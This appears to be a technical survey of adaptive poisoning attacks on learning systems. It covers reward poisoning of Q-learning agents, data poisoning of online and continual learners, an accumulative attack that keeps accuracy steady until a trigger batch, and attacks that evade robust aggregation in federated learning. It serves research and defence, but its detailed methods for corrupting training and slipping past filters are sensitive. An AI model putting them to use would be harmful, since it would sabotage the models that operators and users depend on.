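| Δ₁ | 0.0069 | Below this, the agent eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack |
| Δ₂ | 0.0069 | Below this, no attacker can keep its target policy in place |
| Δ₃ | 0.132 | Above this, an attack that ignores the Q-table is certain to succeed eventually |
| Δ₄ | 1 | Large enough for the fast attack that reads the Q-table to work as designed |

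Δ₁ and Δ₂ happen to be equal in the chain. In general, Δ₁ depends on the smallest gap between the best action and the next best in any state, and Δ₂ on the largest gap that the attacker has to reverse. Both limits apply to every attacker, even one that reads the whole table at every step. In the chain, visibility does not help the attacker in the long run below 0.0069.

The proofs of the first three thresholds require a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the experiments kept it at 0.9. The fourth threshold, Δ₄, comes from simulation. Δ₃ and Δ₄ are sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments attacks of both kinds still succeeded with Δ = 0.1.

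### An attack that ignores the Q-table

The slower attack gives the agent a false but consistent set of rewards. Before training starts, the attacker does the following.

1. It computes the table that the agent would learn from the true rewards.
2. It raises the entries for the actions it wants and lowers the competing entries in the same states.
3. It works out which rewards would lead an agent to learn this altered table.
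4. It sets δ, for each state and action, to the difference between these rewards and the true ones.

During training, the attacker has to see the agent's current state and action but doesn't use the table. Q-learning then converges to the altered table as it would to any other.

The attack is slow because the agent can learn about a state only by visiting it. Once the agent prefers to go right, it reaches the leftmost state only through a run of random left moves. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, it moves left with a probability of 0.05 at each step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues give a recursion for the expected travel time. Solving it for the five-state chain gives 8,040 steps, and each extra state multiplies the time by about 19. The closed formula printed with the recursion gives a much lower number, but it does not satisfy the recursion. In 1,000 simulated runs with Δ = 0.2,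 the attack averaged 9,430 steps.

### An attack that reads the Q-table

The faster attack teaches the agent what to do in one target state at a time, beginning with the state farthest from the start. In the chain, it first makes moving left attractive, so the agent walks to the wall. There it teaches the agent to keep turning left. It then works back along the chain and teaches the agent to go right in each of the other states.

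The attacker needs to see the table for two reasons. First, when the agent takes an action the attacker wants, the attacker raises the reward just enough to rank that action highest in the table, and calculating that amount requires the current entries. Second, the attacker has to know when the agent has learned one behavior before it starts teaching the next. An attack with one fixed set of rewards cannot first draw the agent left and later send it right.

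Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that, if Δ is large enough, the expected number of steps before the attack succeeds is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H / (1 − ε) + ( |A| / (1 − ε) ) · ( |A| / ε )ᵏ · D

The symbols have the following meanings.

- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.
- k is the number of target states, where the attacker cares what the agent does.
- H is the maximum length of an episode, after which the agent returns to the start.
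- D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between, when the agent takes the best route but still explores at rate ε.

The number of target states, k, must be small because the bound contains the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, this factor is 20 for one target state, 400 for two and 8,000 for three. The factor arises because the agent may have to pass through a state where the attacker has already taught it to go the wrong way. It then gets past only by exploring, and it takes any particular random action with probability ε/|A|, or 1 in 20 in this example. In the worst case these delays multiply. The bound therefore grows only polynomially with the number of states if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and if D and H are also polynomial in |S|. Grid worlds, where the agent moves between neighbouring squares, satisfy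 the condition on D.

The chain is not a good example of this theorem. The paper's appendix describes a target action in every state, which would make k equal to 4 in the five-state chain and the factor 20⁴, or 160,000, but the attack took an average of 30.4 steps with Δ = 1. The bound covers any order of target states, so it doesn't account for how teaching the farthest state first avoids most of the delays.

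### How much of the gap is proved

According to the paper's abstract, non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but the theorem is weaker. It gives an upper bound for one particular attack that ignores the table, which does not rule out a faster attack. The bound is proportional to the fifth power of the time the agent needs to try every action in every state, and that time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The chain calculation shows that the wait is long for an agent that already prefers to go right, but neither the main text nor the appendix contains a general lower bound for all attacks that ignore the table.

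The other evidence is experimental. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to search for the best attack that doesn't use the table, and compared it with the fast attack on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states. They set Δ to 2 for all attackers and ran each test 1,000 times. As the chain got longer, the time taken by the best attack they found without the table rose roughly exponentially, while the time taken by the attacks that use it rose linearly. A better search might still find a faster attack that doesn't use the table.

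These runs allow a fairer comparison than the figures of 9,430 and 30.4 steps, because the slower attack in that pair could change each reward by only 0.2, while the faster one could change it by 1. The proof for the fast attack also requires large changes. In the chain, Δ₄ is more than seven times Δ₃ and as large as the reward for reaching the goal. When the researchers varied Δ, the best attack that read the table succeeded in 13 steps at Δ = 1, while the best attack that ignored it remained slow. At Δ = 0.1, reading the table brought no advantage. An attacker who can make only small changes to the rewards may be unable to control what the agent learns, even when it knows exactly what the agent needs to learn next.

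An attacker who can read the Q-table also needs a good plan. On two chains and a grid of 100 squares, a standard learning algorithm that could read the Q-table but had to discover an attack from scratch never achieved all the target actions. It succeeded when it started from the hand-designed fast attack and improved on it. For one target policy on the grid, this cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

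### Steering an agent without seeing what it has learned

An attacker who sees neither the agent's parameters nor its learning algorithm can still exploit the agent's ability to learn. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) study an attacker who observes only the agent's states, actions and rewards. The attacker lowers the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy and otherwise does nothing. They call this the "adaptive target attack", although it does not adapt to what the agent has learned.

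Their guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent chooses nearly optimal actions during most of its training in the environment with the altered rewards. If the penalty is large enough to make the target policy optimal, the agent will then mostly follow that policy. The attacker will also alter few rewards, because it changes a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. If the agent has two possible actions and takes the wrong one in 5% of steps, the attacker alters 5% of the rewards.

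The assumption excludes the difficulty that made the five-state chain slow. A Q-learning agent that rarely reaches the leftmost state takes a long time to learn what to do there, whether the rewards are true or false. Xu and Singh show that a blind attack works if the agent learns the altered task quickly, but the attacker in the chain needed to see the Q-table because the agent learned slowly.

### An upper limit for every adaptive attacker

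*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the worst damage any attacker could do to a model that keeps learning from a stream of data, so a defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's strategy. At each step, the incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability. The attacker sees the whole history of the model's parameters and may choose any poisoned example from an allowed set, such as all points within a certain distance of the true mean.

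Bose and colleagues measure damage as the long-run average of a loss L(θ), such as the model's error rate. If the attacker follows a fixed policy, the parameters keep changing, but under suitable conditions their distribution converges to a stationary distribution, which further updates leave unchanged. The damage is then the expected loss under this distribution.

Finding the worst attack becomes a linear programme, which means optimising a linear objective under linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities of each combination of parameters and poisoned example. The objective is the expected loss, and the constraints require the distribution to be stationary. Because the parameters can take infinitely many values, the programme has infinitely many variables and constraints, so a computer cannot solve it directly.

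Bose and colleagues instead use its dual, a related problem whose solutions give upper limits on the original one. They pick any function V that assigns a number to each parameter value and prove that the average loss of every adaptive attack is at most

max over θ and a of { E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) + L(θ) }

where a is the poisoned example the attacker has ready, θ′ is the parameter value after the next update, and E is the average over the random arrival of clean or poisoned data. In a stationary distribution, V(θ′) and V(θ) have the same average and cancel out. The average of the expression in braces is therefore the average loss, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. A badly chosen V gives a valid but useless limit, while the best V can, under further mathematical conditions, give the exact damage of the strongest attack.

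The method applies in principle to any update rule, but computing a good limit is hard. Bose and colleagues do so for two problems. The first is estimating the mean of normally distributed data, where V is a quadratic function and an efficient algorithm can find the best such function. Their proposed defence adds random noise to each update, and they report that this significantly lowers error under attack. That result is hard to reconcile with their update rule, because the noise averages zero and is independent of the data. An attacker who follows the training can subtract the noise's effect and carry on as before, so the noise only adds its own variance to the squared error.

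The second problem is classification with a linear model, which separates two classes by a weighted sum of features. The exact maximum is too hard to compute here, so Bose and colleagues solve an easier problem whose answer is never lower. They tested the limits on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% poison, using 30 features extracted by an existing neural network. Every attack they tried, including two that read the parameters at each step, did less damage than the computed limit. The theorem predicts this result, but the result does not show whether the limits are close to the damage from the worst possible attack. The tests also did not compare the best adaptive attack with the best static one.

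The limits can also help in choosing a learner's settings. Bose and colleagues chose the learning rate and the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, based on the sum of the loss on clean data and a multiple of the computed limit. They tuned these settings on several pairs of handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, and tested them on 1 and 7. They also applied the method to a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. Poorly chosen settings led to higher limits and more damage from actual attacks. Extending the method to deep networks remains future work.

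### A case where watching adds little

The dual bound can show how little an attacker gains by watching a simple learner. The following example and its arithmetic are this report's own. A learner tracks a mean with the rule

new estimate = 0.9 · old estimate + 0.1 · new point

The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1. Each incoming point has a 10% chance of being poison, which can take any value from −5 to +5. The damage is the long-run mean squared error.

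Without poison, the variance v of the estimate satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.01, so the error is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05.

A static attacker can send +5 every time. The incoming points then have a mean of 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, so the estimate fluctuates around that value. The points have a mean square of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 25 = 3.4 and a variance of 3.4 − 0.5² = 3.15. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.01 · 3.15/0.19, or 0.166. Adding the squared bias of 0.25 gives an error of about 0.42.

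For the adaptive attacker, let V(θ) = 7.83θ², where 7.83 is the multiple that gives the lowest limit. If the current estimate is θ and the poisoned point is a, the expected square of the next estimate is

0.81θ² + 0.018θa + 0.01 · (0.9 + 0.1a²)

The attacker makes this as large as possible by sending 5 with the same sign as θ, which gives 0.81θ² + 0.09|θ| + 0.034. Multiplying by 7.83, subtracting 7.83θ² and adding the loss θ² leaves

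0.266 + 0.705|θ| − 0.488θ²

This has its maximum of about 0.52 at |θ| = 0.72. No adaptive attack can therefore produce a long-run error above about 0.52.

Poisoning alone raises the error from 0.05 to 0.42. An attacker who also watches the estimate can raise it by at most another quarter, and possibly less, because the best adaptive attack may fall short of that limit. The update gives every new point the same weight regardless of the estimate, so the attacker gains little from knowing more than the estimate's sign. A static attacker who always pushes upwards usually pushes in the right direction anyway. The Q-learning agent is different because its table determines which states it visits next, and therefore which states an attacker can teach it about.

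### Limiting the attacker's time instead of its share of the data

The limits that Bose and colleagues prove depend on the share of poisoned examples, which may be hard to know if one person can open thousands of accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, instead limit the attack's duration and allow any number of poisoned examples within that time. Their defence relies on timestamps that the attacker cannot forge. For instance, someone can submit a misleading headline to a news site but cannot give it last year's publication date.

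In their method, the learner trains a new model in each period, using only the data from the last n periods, and takes a majority vote of the latest k models. An attack that lasts τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 of these models. Suppose the learner trains a model every month on the last two months of data and takes a majority vote of the latest twelve. A three-month attack can affect at most four of them. If eleven of the twelve would have given the correct answer without the attack, at least seven still do, which is a majority.

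Bose and colleagues classify this as protection against a static attacker, because Wang and Feizi treat the poisoned dataset as a single finished object. But the guarantee covers every dataset that an attacker could produce within the time limit. An attacker who watched each month's model and adapted the poison would also produce one of these datasets, so they could not overturn the vote either. This requires only that the honest contributors supply the same data they would have supplied without the attack.

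The defence works because each model is trained from scratch and old poisoned data drops out of its training set after n periods. If a model instead continues from last month's parameters, an early corruption can influence every later update. Bose and colleagues' bounds cover such learners, but they limit only the average damage over a long run. Wang and Feizi's method can certify an individual prediction, provided that the attack is short enough and the vote is not too close.

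## Experiments on models that learn from a data stream

Experiments can test attackers in settings that the proofs do not cover, such as neural networks trained on a stream of images. In five studies published between 2018 and 2024, attackers who accounted for the order of the data or the model's current parameters usually did more damage than those who did not. It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from what they could see, because the better-informed attackers often also had a better method or a larger budget.

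### Knowing the order of the data

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies a linear classifier that updates its weights after each example and never revisits earlier ones. It defines two attackers. Both know the whole stream in advance, including its order, and the learner's algorithm and settings. Each can change up to K examples, as long as every feature stays between −1 and +1.

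The semi-online attacker wants to maximize the final classifier's errors, which fits a company that trains on a stream and then deploys the result. The fully-online attacker wants to maximize the total error over all the classifiers that the learner passes through, which fits a system that makes predictions while it learns, such as one that forecasts share prices.

Both are static attackers with complete information, like the "clairvoyant" attacker in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's control problem, so they don't need to watch the training. To decide how to change example xᵢ, they compute its effect on the attacker's objective F at the final weights w_T:

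∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂w_T · ∂w_T/∂w_{T−1} · … · ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

The last factor is the example's immediate effect on the weights. The factors between the first and the last measure how much of that effect survives each later update, so the same change can matter more at one position in the stream than at another.

Wang and Chaudhuri compared these attackers with two others. One ignores the order of the data: it computes its poison with a method designed for learners that train on a whole dataset at once, and inserts it at random positions. The other flips labels. The tests used streams of 400 examples from four problems: artificial points on a plane, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam and legitimate email. The best order-aware attack lowered accuracy more than either alternative, although no attack was very effective on the artificial points. Wang and Chaudhuri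 show the gap as curves and don't summarize it in a single number.

The best positions for changed examples depended on the learning rate. When the rate was constant or fell slowly, the semi-online attacker mostly changed examples near the end, because later clean examples weaken the effect of an early change. When the rate fell in proportion to 1/t, the 400th step was 1/400 the size of the first for the same gradient, so the attacker concentrated on the start. With constant or slowly falling rates, the fully-online attacker changed early examples or spread its changes across the stream, since early damage affects many later classifiers. An attacker who knew only the learning rate and when its own examples would arrive could probably use some of these patterns without seeing anyone else's data.

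The comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the order, because the order-blind attacker also created its poison with a different method. A cleaner test would shuffle the order-aware attacker's own poisoned examples within the stream.

### Filters against attackers who know them

A follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019), tested filters that discard suspicious examples before the learner uses them. It redefined the fully-online attacker, who now sees the stream only up to the present and can add poison only at preset positions. The semi-online attacker still knows the whole stream and can insert examples anywhere. Both attackers know the filter.

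Each filter gives an example a score and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. In the table, x is the example's features, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of the two classes, and μ is the average for the example's labeled class. The defender computes these averages from clean data that the attacker cannot alter.

| Filter | Score | Against the semi-online attacker | Against the fully-online attacker |
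|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖x‖ | Weakest: slows the attack but never blocks it | Weakest |
| Distance to class average | ‖x − μ‖ | Blocks the attack only at strict thresholds | Better than the norm filter on three of four datasets |
| Slab | \|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ)\| | Strongest: can block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples | Strongest on all four datasets |

The norm filter is weak because it limits the length of a poisoned example but not its direction. The attacker can keep sending examples that point from the current weights towards the target weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of λ/ε, where λ is the length of the target weight vector and ε is the distance from it that the attacker will accept. The Slab filter limits movement along the line between the two class averages, which an attacker has to use to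 reverse the classifier. Every semi-online attacker in the tests tried to reverse the classifier, so the results probably show this filter at its best.

An attack that had beaten many filters on fixed datasets was ineffective here. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack ignoring the order of the data. The fully-online attacker, by contrast, could do serious damage without knowing future data if the learning problem was hard enough. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial problems in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the learner uses only a norm filter. With a single feature, the attacker can never cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features and only one in each clean example, it can almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples. This is because each clean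 example corrects only one weight, while a poisoned example can shift all of them slightly, and about 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between clean examples that affect the same weight.

Results on the real datasets followed the same pattern. Errors were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on a film review dataset with 100 features. On the film reviews, when the filters were weak, the attacker caused more errors than the number of examples it planted.

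### A quiet phase before the damage

Anyone monitoring a model may notice an attack that lowers its accuracy a little at every step. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged for many steps while making the model highly sensitive to one later batch of training data, called the trigger batch. A single update on that batch then ruins the model. The trigger batch acts during training and lowers the model's accuracy in general, unlike a backdoor trigger.

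The attack relies on an approximation of what one training step does. If the model has parameters θ and trains on a batch B with learning rate β, its loss on separate validation data V changes by about

−β · ∇L(V; θ) · ∇L(B; θ)

In normal training, the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker looks for parameters at which the model still works but the product is strongly negative. If β is 0.1, a product of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.2, while a product of −20 raises it by about 2, even if the batch is clean.

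During the quiet phase, the attacker designs each update so that one part follows the clean gradient, which maintains accuracy, and the other moves the parameters towards values where the product is negative. Both parts depend on the model's current parameters, so the attacker has to read the model before every update. The second part also requires knowing how the gradients change as the parameters move. The attacker also has to know the trigger batch in advance, even when that batch is clean.

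Pang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the image classifier ResNet-18. They trained the model normally for 20,000 steps and ran the quiet phase for 1,000. Accuracy was then 82.09%, and one update on a clean trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%. Without the quiet phase, one update on a poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. These results come from simulated federated learning, where the attacker altered gradients directly and the learner clipped (shrank) any gradient longer than 10. The next table shows accuracy after the final update at different clipping limits.

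| Maximum gradient length | One poisoned batch, no quiet phase | Quiet phase, then a clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.18% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Without a limit on the size of each update, an attacker can destroy the model with one very large update, without preparation. With this limit, the attacker has to spread the attack over many steps, and reading the model lets it do so without an obvious loss of accuracy. Very strict clipping mostly stops the attack, but Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows normal training.

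The damage was much smaller when the attacker could make only slight changes to the training images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the final update reduced accuracy by 11.03 percentage points, from 81.16% to 70.13%, compared with 2.86 points for a poisoned batch alone. A version that also raised the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 caused some slightly larger drops, but an attacker who controls only the data could not normally make that change.

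These figures overstate the benefit of reading the model, because the quiet attacker corrupted 1,000 updates and the comparison attacker only one. To test visibility alone, an experiment could record the corruptions from one run and replay them in another where the data arrive in a different order. If the replayed attack failed, that would show that the attacker needs to see the current model and that many chances to interfere are not enough. The method suggests that the replayed attack would at least be weaker, but these experiments do not measure by how much.

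### Giving data poisoners the access that gradient attackers have

Corrupted gradients have usually done more damage to neural networks than corrupted examples. But gradient attackers can usually recalculate their attack at every step, while data poisoners usually prepare theirs once. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) removed this difference by letting both attackers act at every step.

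The gradient attacker and the data poisoner both read the model's current parameters and know the optimiser and the aggregation rule. Neither sees the clean batch, so they estimate its gradients from other data with the same distribution. The gradient attacker sends a malicious gradient directly. The data poisoner computes the same gradient and then searches for images that would produce a similar one. This search may fail because each image has only 3,072 adjustable values, while the main model in the tests had 1.6 million parameters.

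The results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, every gradient attack reduced the model to random guessing using poison equal to 1% of each batch. The best data attack made training break down in three of four runs. It copied a gradient attack called "Little is Enough", which shifts the average gradient by a chosen multiple of its normal variation. Two other data attacks at most slowed training slightly.

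With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, most of the gap between gradient attacks and data poisoning remained. At 1% poison, gradient attackers still reduced the model to random guessing, but data poisoners only lowered its best accuracy from 67.1% to about 66%. Even with 20% poison, the model reached at least 61%, although it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four.

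Equal access therefore closed most of the gap for one attack under plain gradient descent, but very little of it under Adam. The remaining difference under Adam must come from the kind of corruption, since both attackers had the same view and the same number of chances. This supports Avent and colleagues' conjecture that corrupted updates are more powerful than corrupted examples, at least for the methods tested. By contrast, Bouaziz and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues that the two are equivalent in convex problems, where the loss has no poor local minima for training to get stuck in.

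It is less certain how much of the usual gap under plain gradient descent comes from interaction. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attackers, who poisoned the data only once, slightly lowered the accuracy of neural networks but never made them useless. This suggests that interaction matters a great deal, but the earlier studies used other methods and models, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test their own data attack with all of its poison fixed in advance.

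Knowledge of the aggregation rule also helped the data poisoner. One test used Multi-Krum, a robust rule that averages only gradients close to one another, set to tolerate 10% poison. With 5% poison, images built to imitate the "Little is Enough" attack got through the filter 91% of the time and sharply lowered accuracy, while images built to reverse the average gradient almost never got through. The "Little is Enough" attacker chooses the size of its shift by calculating how the rule will treat it, so the attacker needs to know the rule but not the other participants' current gradients.

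### Attacking a model with and without its parameters

In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) compared three levels of visibility more directly. They studied continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. The attacker tries to make the model forget the first task by slightly altering some examples for later tasks while keeping their labels correct. It chooses the alterations so that the altered examples produce gradients similar to those of mislabelled examples from the first task.

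The white-box attacker reads the model's parameters. The grey-box attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, so it trains a surrogate. The black-box attacker has to use a surrogate with a different architecture. The model learned five tasks, and the attacker poisoned the last two. The table shows the final accuracy on the first task when 5% of the training data for those two tasks was poisoned. The first three learners protect parameters that were important for earlier tasks, while generative replay creates imitations of old examples and trains on them.

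| Learner and data | No attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
| Online elastic weight consolidation, rotated digits | 64.8% | 52.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence, rotated digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% |
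| Generative replay, house numbers | 71.0% | 59.8% | 61.8% | 58.8% |
| Generative replay, pairs of digits | 87.1% | 65.7% | 66.7% | 63.7% |

On the rotated digits, the black-box attacker did between 45% and 64% of the white-box attacker's damage. On the house numbers and pairs of digits, the black-box attacker did slightly more damage than the white-box attacker, but the differences were within the margins of error. Liu and Ditzler's conclusion that white-box attacks cause the largest loss of accuracy is therefore true only of the rotated digits at this level of poison. The ranking was less consistent with only 1% poison.

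Even in this comparison, the attackers differ in their access to data as well as to the model. The white-box attacker has the exact training data for the first task, while the other two have only a separate sample from the same source. This difference may explain part of the white-box advantage on the rotated digits.

A much simpler attack did far more damage without using the model. The attacker inserted examples from the first task, with false labels, into the later tasks. At the same 5% level, this reduced accuracy on the first task to between 4% and 33%, depending on the learner and dataset. Control over labels was thus much more useful to the attacker than access to the parameters. However, false labels are easier to detect. In one test on handwritten zeros and ones, a filter that could discard 5% of the data caught 98% of the mislabelled examples but only 8% of the subtly altered ones.

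### Small models and extensive access

These experiments used much smaller models than many current systems use. In Wang and colleagues' fully-online tests, the streams contained at most 1,000 examples, and their learners were linear. The largest victim model in the five studies was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, compared with 13 billion in the largest language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The advantage from reading parameters may be larger or smaller for models of that size. Attacking them would also require much more computation at every step, and Bouaziz and colleagues say that the computation required already prevented them from testing larger models and datasets.

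The attackers also had unusual access. Most could read the parameters at every step or knew enough to calculate them, while Liu and Ditzler's grey-box and black-box attackers got no information from the victim model. A person who submits feedback to a chatbot and sees only its answers has access somewhere between these extremes. Bose and colleagues' experiment on ratings of chatbot answers used data closer to this setting, but its strongest attackers could read the parameters. A direct test would give several attackers the same budget and method, and let one read the parameters, another see only the model's answers, and another see nothing.

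## Experiments in federated learning

Federated learning allows the fullest test of how much visibility helps an attacker. Clients normally see the global model but not one another's updates or the aggregation rule. In a simulation, researchers can show the attacker the updates, the rule, both or neither, without changing the number of malicious clients.

In these tests, seeing the other clients' updates helped an attacker little when all clients had similar data, because the attacker could estimate those updates from its own. Knowing the aggregation rule usually helped more. In later tests, attackers who saw only the global models but planned across many rounds did more damage than attackers who saw every update and treated each round separately.

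### How the server combines updates

Under plain averaging, one large update can outweigh all the others, as in the hospital example. Robust rules limit this in several ways. Researchers call these rules "Byzantine-robust", after the distributed computing term for participants who may send anything.

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' proposed values, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Suppose ten clients propose changes to one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and two are malicious and each send −5. The plain average is −0.93. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end removes both −5s, along with 0.14 and 0.16, and the remaining six values average 0.07. If the two malicious clients had instead sent the honest average of 0.09, the trimmed mean would have been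 0.09.

Any value below 0.02 would have had the same effect as −5, so the attackers gain nothing by sending an extreme number. But they do need to know the direction of the honest clients' updates. If they guess wrong and send +5, the result is 0.11, and the model takes a slightly larger step in the right direction. The median, which keeps only the middle value for each parameter, has the same weakness.

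Krum adopts one client's update and discards the rest. For each update, the server sums the squared distances to its n − c − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and c is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects. It then chooses the update with the smallest sum. An attacker whose update is chosen controls the whole step, but the update has to lie close to the others to be chosen. An attacker who can see the other updates can calculate exactly how far from them its own can be and still be chosen.

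Norm bounding limits the length of each update but not its direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, write the rule as

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

where Δ is a client's update, ‖Δ‖ is its length and M is the limit. If M is 5, the server shrinks an update of length 20 to a quarter of its size and leaves an update of length 3 unchanged. It then averages the results.

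### Seeing every client or only one's own

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attacker knew the aggregation rule, read the global model in every round and tried to move each parameter in the opposite direction from honest training. In the full-knowledge setting it also had the data and updates of all 100 clients, while in the partial-knowledge setting it had only those of its own 20, including the honest updates they would otherwise have sent.

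Each cell in the table gives the error rates, in per cent, without an attack, with a partial-knowledge attack and with a full-knowledge attack, each averaged over 50 runs.

| Model and data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
| Neural network, handwritten digits | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
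| Neural network, clothing | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| Neural network, tissue images | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Neural network, breast cancer records | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the attacker with partial knowledge did roughly 85% or more of the damage that full knowledge allowed. The largest exception was logistic regression with a trimmed mean, where the attacker added 11 percentage points to the error rate with partial knowledge and 40 with full knowledge.

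An attacker with partial knowledge does less damage when it mispredicts the direction in which honest clients will change the model's parameters. Fang and colleagues measured how often the predictions were right for the neural network trained on handwritten digits, with updates combined by a trimmed mean. Using its own 20 clients, the attacker predicted the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters on average. With 50 clients in total, 10 of them malicious, it was correct for 72%. Wrong predictions help training and partly cancel the effect of the right ones, which may be why partial knowledge did only about half as much damage as full knowledge in this case.

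Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who had partial knowledge and assumed the wrong aggregation rule. In the logistic regression task, their attacks lost most or all of their effect. An attack built for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 14% to 70%, but one built for the trimmed mean left it at 14%. The attack built for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 12% to 25%, while the one built for Krum raised it to only 15%.

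Whether an attacker poisons the data or the model could matter more than either kind of knowledge. In another test, a data poisoner knew the training data of all 100 clients and used ten days of computing time to prepare 240 poisoned examples. Under plain averaging, these raised the error rate from 10% to at most 15%, while a model poisoner with partial knowledge raised it to 54%. However, only the model poisoner could adapt during training, an imbalance that Bouaziz and colleagues removed in their experiments.

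### Four attackers

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, separated the two kinds of knowledge more fully by testing four attackers: one who knew both the genuine updates and the aggregation rule, one who knew only the updates, one who knew only the rule, and one who knew neither. All four received the global model in every round.

Each attacker averages honest updates and shifts the result as far as possible in a harmful direction. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can simulate it to find the largest shift that still gets through. An attacker who doesn't know the rule keeps the malicious update about as close to the honest ones as they are to one another, since most robust rules discard outliers. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates compute substitutes from the clean data on their own devices.

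The main test trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. The table includes four rules besides Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. Multi-Krum uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then averages them. Bulyan selects a group in the same way, then applies a form of trimmed mean. Adaptive federated averaging drops updates whose direction differs too much from the average. The filter in the last row, proposed by Fang and colleagues, removes updates that seem to make the model worse on the server's own validation data. The four right-hand columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the strongest attack of each kind.

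| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows updates and rule | Knows rule only | Knows updates only | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| Adaptive federated averaging | 66.8% | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |
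| Trimmed mean with Fang and colleagues' filter | 66.8% | 56.3 | 56.0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Average | | 45.1 | 42.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 45.6 and 44.5 in the Bulyan row to attackers who cannot see the genuine updates, but its results table lists both figures under attackers who can.)

On average, attacks did about 2 percentage points more damage when the attacker saw the genuine updates and about 8 points more when the attacker knew the aggregation rule. Each effect was about the same with or without the other kind of knowledge. The 2-point difference may be noise. Each figure is an average of three runs, and one attack did 3.9 points more damage to Multi-Krum without the genuine updates than with them, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance differences between runs.

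The 8-point figure probably understates the value of knowing the rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried two new attacks that do not use the rule, plus the older "Little is Enough", and the table shows only the most effective one against each rule. An attacker who did not know the rule would have to choose one attack beforehand. When the attacker could not see the genuine updates, the two new attacks averaged 31.9 and 29.3 points across the seven rules, so knowing the rule would add about 11 to 14 points.

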